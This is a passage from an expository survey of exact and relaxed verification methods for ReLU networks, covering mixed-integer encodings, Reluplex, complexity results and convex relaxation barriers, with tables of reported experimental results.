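A hybrid zonotope represents a ReLU network exactly but leaves the search over its binary terms to a mixed-integer solver. A verifier can also encode the network directly as constraints for the solver. Logic solvers use similar constraints but delay splitting a ReLU into its two cases as long as possible. Both approaches are complete but can take exponential time.

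### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables can only take whole-number values. A network's linear steps and stable neurons don't need such variables. For each unstable neuron, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add one binary variable d, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

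a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − d), and a ≤ u·d.

This encoding is the hybrid zonotope's exact description of a ReLU in different notation, with d = (1 + b)/2. Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0.

The solver first lets d take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem a linear program. This relaxes the ReLU to the triangle, as with a hybrid zonotope. Multiplying a ≤ u·d by −l and a ≤ z − l(1 − d) by u, then adding them, cancels the d terms and leaves the triangle's top edge.

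In the running example, the relaxed program reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x = y = 1 and a = d = 0.5. Since d is a fraction, the solver branches on it. With d = 0 the output is x, and with d = 1 it is y, so both cases have a maximum of 1. Solving these three linear programs proves the property, which no number of input bisections could do.

Max pooling needs one binary variable for each candidate, and the variables must add up to 1 so that exactly one candidate is selected as the maximum. Before building the constraints, the verifier drops any candidate whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound. The same check works on a classifier's outputs, where the solver can ignore any wrong label whose score can never be the highest.

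### Why exact solvers need tight bounds

Any valid l and u give a correct encoding, but they affect how much the solver has to search. Some early verifiers used a single constant M for each neuron, with −M in place of l and M in place of u, which is why this kind of encoding is usually called "big-M". In the running example, the relaxed maximum is then 1 + M/2, which is 1.5 for M = 1, 6 for M = 10 and 501 for M = 1,000. One branch still settles the question because there is only one unstable neuron. With a hundred unstable neurons, bounds this loose would prevent the solver from discarding most cases until it had fixed nearly every neuron.

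Using one constant M for both bounds can make the relaxation looser than necessary, even when M is as small as possible. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between −0.1 and 10. At z = 0, the triangle relaxation built from these bounds limits the output a to about 0.1, while the relaxed encoding with M = 10 allows it to reach 5.

Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables, since a neuron proved stable doesn't need one. Exact solvers therefore depend on bound propagation, or a slower method of bounding the hidden neurons, before they start searching.

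Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, computes these bounds in stages. It tries interval arithmetic first and stops if this shows the neuron is stable, because tighter bounds would not change the encoding. Otherwise, it solves linear programs for the neuron's minimum and maximum. In the first layer it uses only intervals, which are exact there because the inputs vary independently.

The effect of each design choice was measured by removing it, in tests on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. Times are averages per image.

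| Version | Time for bounds (s) | Time for search (s) | Mean cases explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for every possible image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| −M and M in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

Staging roughly halves the total time and leaves the search unchanged, since it skips only work that could not affect the encoding. The third row uses one set of bounds for all images instead of a new set for the region around each one. After an initial 3,593 seconds, this saves time computing bounds for each image, but it makes the search about 700 times as long. Replacing l and u with −M and M increases the time to compute the bounds even more than it increases the search time, probably because the linear programs for later layers include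 the loosened encoding of earlier ones, so the looseness compounds.

Four earlier mixed-integer verifiers lacked some or all of these features. None had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not time them directly. They instead used these tests to estimate that MIPVerify was at least ten times faster.

### What MIPVerify could verify

Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on several digit classifiers using the MNIST test set, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image on eight processors. The results below are for ε = 0.1. "Certified" training here minimises a bound from a linear or semidefinite program. The last column is the gap between the proven upper and lower limits on the error.

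| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time (s) | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Certified (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 0.01% |
| Small convolutional | Certified (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 3.00% |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 0% |
| One hidden layer | Certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 312 | 16.45% |

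The number of unstable neurons and the number of wrong labels that the verifier can rule out in advance are better guides to difficulty than a network's total size. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long per image as the one with 48,064, and MIPVerify left far more of the smaller network's images unresolved. The verifier could rule out none of the nine wrong labels in advance on the smaller network, but almost seven on the larger one.

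The two small convolutional networks differ only in training. The adversarially trained one had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. Tjeng and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training loss that rewards stable neurons. They also found that networks with many zero weights were easier to verify.

The largest network had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At ε = 8/255, MIPVerify averaged 15 seconds per image and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. The network was much larger than any a complete verifier had handled before, but certified training had made it unusually easy to verify. It had also made the network not very useful, since it mislabelled 72.93% of the unaltered photographs.

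Exact results on small digit classifiers also showed how inaccurate other methods were. With L-infinity perturbations, the best distance to a counterexample that several incomplete verifiers could certify was less than half the true distance. Attacks, by contrast, overestimated robustness. On the small convolutional network trained for ε = 0.4, a strong gradient attack found that 39.22% of test images were already misclassified or could be altered to cause a mistake, but the exact figure was 48.98%.

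A complete verifier loses part of its advantage under a time limit. On the 500-ReLU network, MIPVerify ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier, based on semidefinite programming, had proved robust.

Verifiers still use mixed-integer encodings for small networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, αβ-CROWN combines such an encoding with tight bounds on the hidden layers that it computes by bound propagation.

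### Reluplex and lazy splitting

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over cases with a procedure for a particular kind of arithmetic. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver for linear constraints and ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm that keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts them until all the linear constraints hold or it finds a contradiction.

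Reluplex lets the input and output values of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU function. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex repairs these violations as it runs and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. A mixed-integer solver instead keeps each trial solution inside the triangle relaxation and branches when a binary variable has a fractional value.

In the running example, a counterexample would need x + a > 1. Suppose the simplex method finds x = 1, y = 0, z = −1 and a = 0.5. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but ReLU(−1) is 0, not 0.5. Reluplex can repair this by setting a to 0, which lowers the output to 1. It can instead raise z to 0.5 by moving to x = 0.5 and y = 1, but the output is again 1. Neither repair gives an output above 1, so the simplex method has to adjust the values again.

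If repairs to the same neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits it into two cases. The case z ≥ 0 would need y > 1, and the case z ≤ 0 would need x > 1. Both are impossible, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1, setting a to 0 would give a real counterexample, x = 1 and y = 0, without any split.

Lazy splitting saves the most work when repairs lead quickly to a counterexample or when the linear constraints already contradict the negated property. But these constraints may restrict a ReLU very little before it is split. If the only limits on a are its interval bounds, 0 and 1, the output in the running example can reach 2, compared with 1.5 under the triangle relaxation. Reluplex therefore also derives bounds on its ReLU variables during the search.

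Ehlers combined the triangle relaxation with a different kind of logical search. After choosing the states of some neurons, his solver deduces the states of other neurons where it can. When a combination of states leads to a contradiction, the solver records it as a new constraint. For example, if two particular neurons can't both be active, the solver skips every later case in which they are. Without this record, it might reach the same contradiction in thousands of branches.

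Reluplex handled ACAS Xu networks about ten times as large as those that earlier exact methods could analyse. ReluVal later proved many of the same properties much faster, and MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the nearest counterexample on small digit classifiers. That last comparison is approximate because Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, keeps the lazy treatment of ReLUs and adds more bound propagation and parallel search.

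In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran the first experimental comparison of existing solvers on a common set of problems, some of them from earlier papers. Solvers need to be compared on the same problems because verification times depend heavily on the network and how it was trained. Bunel and colleagues also used the set to look for what makes a problem hard. They judged that the methods of the time were still far from handling realistic networks.

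### How many cases there could be

The number of cases an exact method may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons or inputs. Exponential growth with the number of inputs is known as the curse of dimensionality.

Splitting on k unstable neurons gives 2ᵏ possible combinations of neuron states, or activation patterns. The small convolutional network with certified training had 121 unstable neurons on average, which allows about 3 × 10³⁶ patterns. The adversarially trained version had 546, or about 10¹⁶⁴ patterns.

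A verifier that splits the range of each of d inputs into m parts produces mᵈ boxes. With ten parts per input, ACAS Xu's five inputs give 100,000 boxes, which a fast bound-propagation method can check. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the same division gives 10³⁰⁷² boxes. Even halving each range once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10⁹²⁵ for the photograph.

As the star-set results on ACAS Xu showed, many activation patterns are impossible when a network has few inputs. The patterns that can occur divide the input space into linear regions, and within each one the network computes a single linear formula. The n neurons of the first hidden layer divide a d-dimensional space into at most O(nᵈ) pieces, and each later layer can divide every piece again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*,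 give the resulting limit for a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer:

number of linear regions = O(n^((ℓ−1)d)).

For a fixed number of layers ℓ and inputs d, the limit on the number of regions grows polynomially with the width n. An exact verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each, so its running time is also polynomial in n. But the exponent, (ℓ − 1)d, can be large. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers and five inputs, so its exponent is 30, and doubling the width multiplies the limit by about a billion.

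One layer of 50 neurons can divide the network's input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can make at most 2.4 million to the sixth power, or about 10³⁸. This is far below the 10⁹⁰ patterns that 300 neurons would have if their states were independent, but still far too many to list. For image classifiers, this limit usually doesn't help, because every pattern in a layer may be possible once the layer has at least as many inputs as neurons.

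Actual searches are usually much smaller. On the network with 121 unstable neurons, MIPVerify explored 1.9 cases per image on average and needed no search for at least half the images. Tran and colleagues' exact star method found 421 sets in one ACAS Xu region. The numbers stay low because a small input region crosses few of the boundaries between linear regions, and because a solver can discard a whole group of patterns once a relaxation proves the property for all of them.

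Even so, the next case may be hard to verify. The 500-ReLU network has only one hidden layer, yet MIPVerify left about one in six test images unresolved after 20 minutes on each.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would give one for all the others. In verification, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP because checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network.

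Neural network verification is among the hardest problems in NP because any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be turned into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three variables or negated variables with "or", such as "p or not q or r". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

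One way to do this uses a network with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, let s = p + (1 − q) + r, and let the network compute

1 − ReLU(1 − s).

This equals s when s is below 1, and 1 otherwise. So when the inputs are all 0 or 1, it is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

But inputs can also be fractions. If every input is ½, a clause with three terms has s = 1.5 and scores 1, even if the formula has no solution. To prevent this, the network also computes, for each variable p,

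ReLU(2p − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2p).

This is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and less than 1 in between. The network's output is the sum of all these scores. With n variables and m clauses, it can reach n + m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is always below n + m" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. (The network has m + 2n ReLUs, so it is not much larger than the formula.)

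A verifier that always finished in polynomial time could therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. No such verifier exists unless P = NP.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

Although verification is NP-complete, it could still be easy when the number of inputs, d, is small. In parameterized complexity, a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable in d if an algorithm can solve it in time F(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the problem, F(d) may be huge, and the exponent c does not depend on d. Listing linear regions does not meet this standard, because its running time has d in the exponent of n.

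Froese and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, positivity has no fixed-parameter algorithm when the parameter is the number of input variables. Positivity is the question of whether a network's output is above zero for at least one input. They started from a coloured version of the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to each other, and turned each such problem into a network with one hidden layer and a number of input variables proportional to k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for positivity would therefore give one for the clique problem, and the assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that none exists.

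W[1] is the first level of a hierarchy of complexity classes, and Froese and colleagues showed that the problem moves up this hierarchy as layers are added. With ℓ layers, positivity is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the number of inputs. Approximating the maximum output to within any constant factor is just as hard in this sense. If the number of layers can grow, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, because each layer can multiply the number of linear regions.

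The hardness result for one hidden layer also implies that checking whether one zonotope contains another is hard, both in general and when the number of dimensions is small. ReLU(g·x) is how far the segment from 0 to g extends in the direction of x, so a sum of such terms is how far the zonotope made from those segments extends in that direction. In a network without biases, the neurons with positive output weights therefore describe one zonotope, and those with negative output weights describe another. The output is positive for some x exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first.

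### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also gave lower limits on running time, which relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). This hypothesis stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes a polynomial number of steps multiplied by

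2^O(n log log n / √log n).

This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is at least n for every n from 16 to 65,536.

The refutation affects only some verification results. In the table, n is the network's width and N is its total size.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a counterexample is NP-complete | None | Unchanged |
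| No exact verifier always runs in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No algorithm for positivity runs in time F(d)·Nᶜ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Assumption still open |
| With fixed depth, positivity needs time n^Ω(d) | ETH | Support lost |
| With a fixed number of inputs, positivity needs time n^Ω(ℓ) | ETH | Support lost |
| In d dimensions, zonotope containment needs time n^Ω(d) | ETH | Support lost |

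Froese and colleagues used the rows that are no longer supported to conclude that listing the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. Their reductions are still correct, and the limits may still be true, but ETH can no longer justify them. The same is true of their similar limits for computing a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast its output can change.

The refutation of ETH affects FPT ≠ W[1] less directly. It removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implied. But FPT ≠ W[1] does not imply ETH, so the refutation does not show that FPT = W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses FPT ≠ W[1] in place of ETH to prove limits for many other problems.

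A narrower assumption, proposed by Szeider and described by Molter, could restore the limit n^Ω(d). The assumption is that no algorithm can decide in 2^o(k log k) steps whether a graph whose points form a k × k grid has a clique with one point from each row. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to break it. If it is true, no algorithm can find a clique of size k in an n-point graph in time F(k)·n^o(k). Froese and colleagues' reduction produces a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k, so their limit for positivity should then follow as before.

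A slightly weaker limit based on the number of unstable neurons still holds under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to this hypothesis. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. The paper also shows how reductions transfer this limit to other problems. This applies directly to the network built from a 3-SAT formula above, because that network has m + 2n unstable neurons. ETH had ruled out exact verification in 2^o(k) steps for k unstable neurons, ignoring polynomial factors. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out, for example, 2^(k^0.99) steps.

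The new algorithms don't make existing verifiers faster. They work on logical formulas with clauses of a fixed length, and translating a network's arithmetic into such clauses takes many extra variables. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, where the translation adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no improvement.

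## How much the best convex relaxation can gain

Neurify, DeepPoly, DeepZ, approximate stars and the relaxed mixed-integer program all give an upper bound of 1.5 on the running example. They agree because each relaxes one ReLU at a time, and no such method can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the full triangle at every unstable neuron. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A relaxation can overcome this barrier by relating several variables at once, and on the running example one extra inequality lowers the bound to exactly 1.

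### What the barrier covers

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that the earlier linear methods all solve some version of the same problem. It keeps the network's linear steps and replaces each activation a = σ(z) with two inequalities,

σ_low(z) ≤ a ≤ σ_high(z), for l ≤ z ≤ u,

where σ_low is convex and σ_high is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. The tightest choice is the highest convex function below σ and the lowest concave function above it. For a ReLU, these form the triangle.

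Fast-Lin, Neurify, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly solve this problem approximately by bounding each activation with one line above and one below, and interval propagation gives even looser bounds.

Other verifiers work on the dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each constraint, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so they can stop searching at any time. Salman and colleagues proved that the best possible bound from one dual method equals that of the optimal relaxation, even though the method starts from the exact activation functions instead of their relaxations.

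The barrier therefore applies to any method, primal or dual, that relaxes each activation separately over a range of pre-activation values. It holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, and for max pooling over non-overlapping windows. It does not apply to methods that relax a ReLU together with the linear step before it, that relate neurons within a layer (as semidefinite relaxations do), or that split the problem into cases.

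Whether the barrier limits the bound on a function can depend on how the network computes that function. A max-pooling layer counts as one activation with several inputs, and the lowest concave function above max(x, y) on the unit square is min(1, x + y). If the running example used a max-pooling layer, the optimal relaxation would therefore give an upper bound of exactly 1, instead of the 1.5 it gives with a ReLU.

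### Measuring the gap

The fast methods give looser bounds than the barrier allows, so a better algorithm might recover most of what they miss. To find out, Salman and colleagues computed the optimal bound. They solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron, layer by layer, using the triangles from earlier layers, and then solved one program for each wrong label. They estimated that a network of 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take 11 days on one processor at ten seconds per program. The whole study took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

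The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is a bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that some allowed change could make it misclassify. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the true figure lies in the range shown. The greedy method is a dual algorithm by Wong and Kolter, equivalent to Fast-Lin.

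| Training | ε | Exact solver | Optimal relaxation | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the optimal relaxation does not significantly close the gap. This slightly understates the gain in the first two rows, where the optimal relaxation removed between 35% and 44% of the greedy method's excess. But it still left an error bound around twice the true figure, and it took far more computation than anyone would spend in practice. The gap was small only on networks whose training had already minimised a bound of this kind.

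A second experiment measured the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images from each dataset and a wider range of networks, including convolutional ones. On MNIST, an attack found counterexamples at distances 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxations could certify, except on networks with certified training, where the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. The largest gaps were in deep networks. For an adversarially trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the average certified radius rose from 0.021 with the greedy method to 0.029 with the optimal relaxation, while the attack's average distance was 0.129. Some of this gap may exist because the attack can miss nearer counterexamples.

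As Salman and colleagues note, the barrier matters less if training can adapt the weights to the verifier, as interval training does.

### Relating a neuron to all its inputs

The triangle is loose on the running example because it depends only on the pre-activation, y − x. This is 0 at both the centre of the square and the corner x = y = 1, so the triangle allows a = ReLU(y − x) to reach 0.5 at both. Every convex relaxation has to allow 0.5 at the centre, because the centre is halfway between the corner (0, 1), where a is 1, and the corner (1, 0), where a is 0, and a convex region that contains both of these points also contains their midpoint. A convex relaxation does not have to allow 0.5 at the corner (1, 1).

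An inequality that mentions x directly can tell the two points apart. Since y ≤ 1, the pre-activation y − x is at most 1 − x, and 1 − x is never negative, so

a ≤ 1 − x.

The output x + a is then at most 1, which proves the property without a split. Similarly, x ≥ 0 gives a ≤ y. The triangle's top edge, a ≤ ½(y − x + 1), is the average of a ≤ 1 − x and a ≤ y, so it can never be tighter than the two together. A cut is an inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network.

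Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found all the cuts of this kind for any ReLU neuron whose inputs range over a box. For each input, call the end of its range that makes the pre-activation smaller its low end, and the other its high end. Put a set I of inputs at their low ends and the rest at their high ends, and let p be the resulting pre-activation. Suppose p is at least 0 but would turn negative if one more input, h, moved to its low end. Then

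a ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + p(x_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the limits on the inputs, these cuts describe the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's output and all its inputs. In the running example, I = {x} and h = y give p = 0 and the cut a ≤ 1 − x.

Each suitable choice of I and h gives a cut, so the number of cuts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 9.5. Its pre-activation is 0.5 when any ten inputs are 0 and the others are 1, and it turns negative when an eleventh input drops to 0. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten and then ten ways to choose the eleventh, which gives 1,847,560 cuts. These cuts can also tighten the relaxation considerably. When ten inputs are 1 and ten are 0, the neuron's true output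 is 0.5, but the triangle relaxation allows values up to 5.25, and one of the cuts lowers that limit to 0.5.

A verifier can avoid listing all the cuts by solving the linear program with triangles, adding the cut that the solution violates most, and solving again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find that cut in time proportional to the number of inputs. In the running example, the first solution is x = y = 1 with a = 0.5. It violates a ≤ 1 − x by 0.5, and adding this one cut finishes the proof.

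Two verifiers use this idea. OptC2V adds cuts to a linear program, and FastC2V uses them in bound propagation, where a cut can replace a neuron's usual upper line. On a standard set of test networks, FastC2V proved more than any method restricted by the barrier could, even though it does not solve a linear program.

The cuts also improve exact encodings. The earlier paper *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) encodes a ReLU with one binary variable. If that variable is allowed to take fractional values, the encoding gives the neuron's full convex hull instead of just the triangle. The encoding has exponentially many inequalities, which the solver can again add as needed.

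### Constraints on groups of neurons

The cuts for a single neuron assume that its inputs vary independently, which is true of pixels in an L-infinity box but not of the neurons in a hidden layer. Multi-neuron relaxations capture some of the dependence between neurons by constraining several neurons of a layer together.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For x in [−1, 1], separate triangle relaxations allow one copy of the ReLU to be 0.5 while the other is 0, so the output bounds are −0.5 and 0.5. A joint relaxation of the two neurons includes the constraint that their outputs are equal, so it gives exactly 0.

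The first such method was k-ReLU, which the verifier kPoly uses. It takes groups of at most k unstable neurons and computes joint constraints on their pre-activations and outputs. PRIMA, from 2022, computes approximate convex hulls, which makes joint constraints practical for larger networks. Neither method computes the convex hull of an entire layer.

Grouping unstable neurons doesn't tighten the bound in the running example, which has only one unstable neuron. As Mao and colleagues point out, k-ReLU then reduces to the triangle for every k, so the bound stays at 1.5. The cut a ≤ 1 − x relates the unstable neuron to x, the pre-activation of the stable neuron beside it. Mao and colleagues' version of the relaxation allows constraints to include stable neurons, so it yields this cut and the exact bound.

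### Which functions a relaxation can analyse exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, so a loose bound may come from the network rather than the relaxation. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly, meaning that it finds the true minimum and maximum on every box. They considered the functions that ReLU networks can compute, which are made of straight or flat pieces that join without gaps. In the table, a monotone function never changes direction, and "open" marks questions that the paper did not settle.

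| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower edge | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For an increasing function, intervals are enough. The network builds the function from steps of the form

β − ReLU(β − k·ReLU(x − p)),

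each of which is 0 up to p, rises with slope k and levels off at β. The inner ReLU removes values below 0 and the outer one removes values above β, so the interval bounds on each step are exact. All the steps rise together, so adding up their minimums and maximums is exact too.

The triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for a convex function of one input, even when the function falls and then rises, a case where interval bounds cannot be exact. A network can compute such a function as a straight line plus a positive multiple of one ReLU for each bend. The triangle's two lower edges coincide with the ReLU, so the lower bound at each point is the function's true value. The top edges add up to the straight line that joins the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. A convex function reaches its maximum at one of those ends, so the upper bound is also exact.

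This works whether each ReLU rises to the left or to the right, so a function with k bends has at least 2ᵏ suitable networks. DeepPoly with a fixed lower edge works only if the ReLUs rise in particular directions, which leaves exponentially fewer suitable networks. Baader and colleagues suggest that having more networks to choose from could help certified training, if the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues identified can be solved.

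A multi-neuron relaxation can give exact bounds for any function of one input, because a single hidden layer is enough to compute the function. The output is a linear expression in the layer's values, and a linear expression has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. The bounds are therefore exact if the relaxation computes the hull of the whole layer. The same argument applies to the running example on every box, since it also has one hidden layer.

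With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot bound max(x, y) exactly, no matter how large or deep the network is. This is surprising because the function's minimum and maximum on a box are always at opposite corners, so it is easy to bound directly.

A very small square centred on a point of the line x = y shows why no network helps. The function bends along that line and nowhere else in the square. Unless the centre is one of a finite number of exceptional points, every neuron that remains unstable in the square has a pre-activation that depends only on y − x. At the centre, a relaxation that treats these neurons one at a time must allow the average of the function's values at the two corners off the line, which is half a side length above the true value. It must allow the same excess at the top corner, because y − x is 0 there too, so its upper bound is too high by at least half a side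 length. This is the error of 0.5 in the running example, on a smaller scale.

The theorem rules out bounds that are exact on every box, but with a suitable network, even interval bounds can come within any chosen error of the true range. A network whose bounds are not exact on every box may still be easy to verify in practice.

### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Multi-neuron relaxations are exact for one hidden layer, but not for networks in general. Mao and colleagues proved that even a relaxation that computes the convex hull of every layer can have an arbitrarily large error, using a construction with only one input.

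Let t range over [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute v = ReLU(t + 1) and w = ReLU(t). As t increases, the point (v, w) moves along a bent path, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

2|v − 1| + 2|w − 0.5|,

which is never less than 1 on the path. But the convex hull of the path includes the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and therefore the point (1, 0.5), where the expression is 0. Constraints on later layers can't remove that point, because each layer's relaxation has to accept everything the previous one allows. The lower bound is therefore at most 0 when the true minimum is 1. Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

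Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either. A relaxation that covers the whole network at once is exact, but Mao and colleagues showed that one limited to any fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, is inexact on some network. They insert enough identity layers between the two halves of the example that no group of layers relaxed together reaches from one half to the other. The relaxation can then pass only a convex set from the first half to the second, so it still includes the false point. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks.

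These are worst cases, and the second is artificial, since a verifier could delete the layers that do nothing. The result shows that no fixed relaxation of this kind can be complete. It gives little information about the size of the errors on trained networks, which Salman and colleagues measured for the triangle relaxation.

### Rewriting the network or splitting the region

Mao and colleagues give two ways to get exact bounds from the layer-by-layer convex hull. One is to rewrite the network. If its output v has true minimum m and maximum M, adding the layers

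m + ReLU(v − m) − ReLU(v − M)

does not change what it computes on the region. The two pre-activations always differ by M − m, so the two ReLU outputs differ by between 0 and M − m. These are linear inequalities, so they remain true throughout the convex hull, and the new output cannot leave [m, M]. As a practical method this is circular, because the verifier would have to know the answer before rewriting the network. The theorem's purpose is to show that a suitable network always exists.

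Mao and colleagues make an uneven comparison when they present this as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot do. Their theorem concerns one fixed region, while the impossibility result for max(x, y) requires exact bounds on every box. On one fixed region, clipping makes even interval bounds exact, as the clipped version of the running example showed. When both kinds of relaxation have to be exact on every box, max(x, y) does separate them.

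The other way is to split the input region into convex pieces that stay convex after every layer. The convex hull then adds no false points, so the bounds on each piece are exact. Such a split always exists, because a piece on which every neuron is stable stays convex. Larger pieces often stay convex too, so branch and bound may need fewer cases with a multi-neuron relaxation than with the triangle relaxation.

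Mao and colleagues illustrate the saving with a network that finds the maximum of d inputs by repeating the running example. The layer-by-layer hull needs no splits, while branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. However, this count assumes that the verifier splits in the worst order and closes a case only when every neuron in it is stable. A verifier that only has to prove that the output never exceeds 1 can split the last comparison first. In one of the two cases, the output is the last input, which proves the property immediately. The other case is the same problem with one input fewer, so 20 inputs take only 20 cases.

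### Joint constraints for a few neurons

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) tried computing joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, because computing them for a whole network is slow. They added the method to Marabou.

The method starts from DeepPoly's bounds. It scores each unstable neuron with a rule adapted from those that branch and bound uses to pick the next neuron to split. It then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score and generates constraints that add or subtract their relaxation errors. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To tighten a constraint, the method bounds it separately for every combination of the neurons' states and keeps the loosest result, which is valid for all of them. Linear programs then use the new constraints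 to narrow bounds throughout the network. The method repeats this process up to ten times before Marabou begins its search, during which Marabou uses ordinary DeepPoly.

Shmuel and Katz compared this with plain DeepPoly and with a version that generates joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons in every layer. The table shows how many robustness queries on digit classifiers each version settled within 235 minutes. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

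| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
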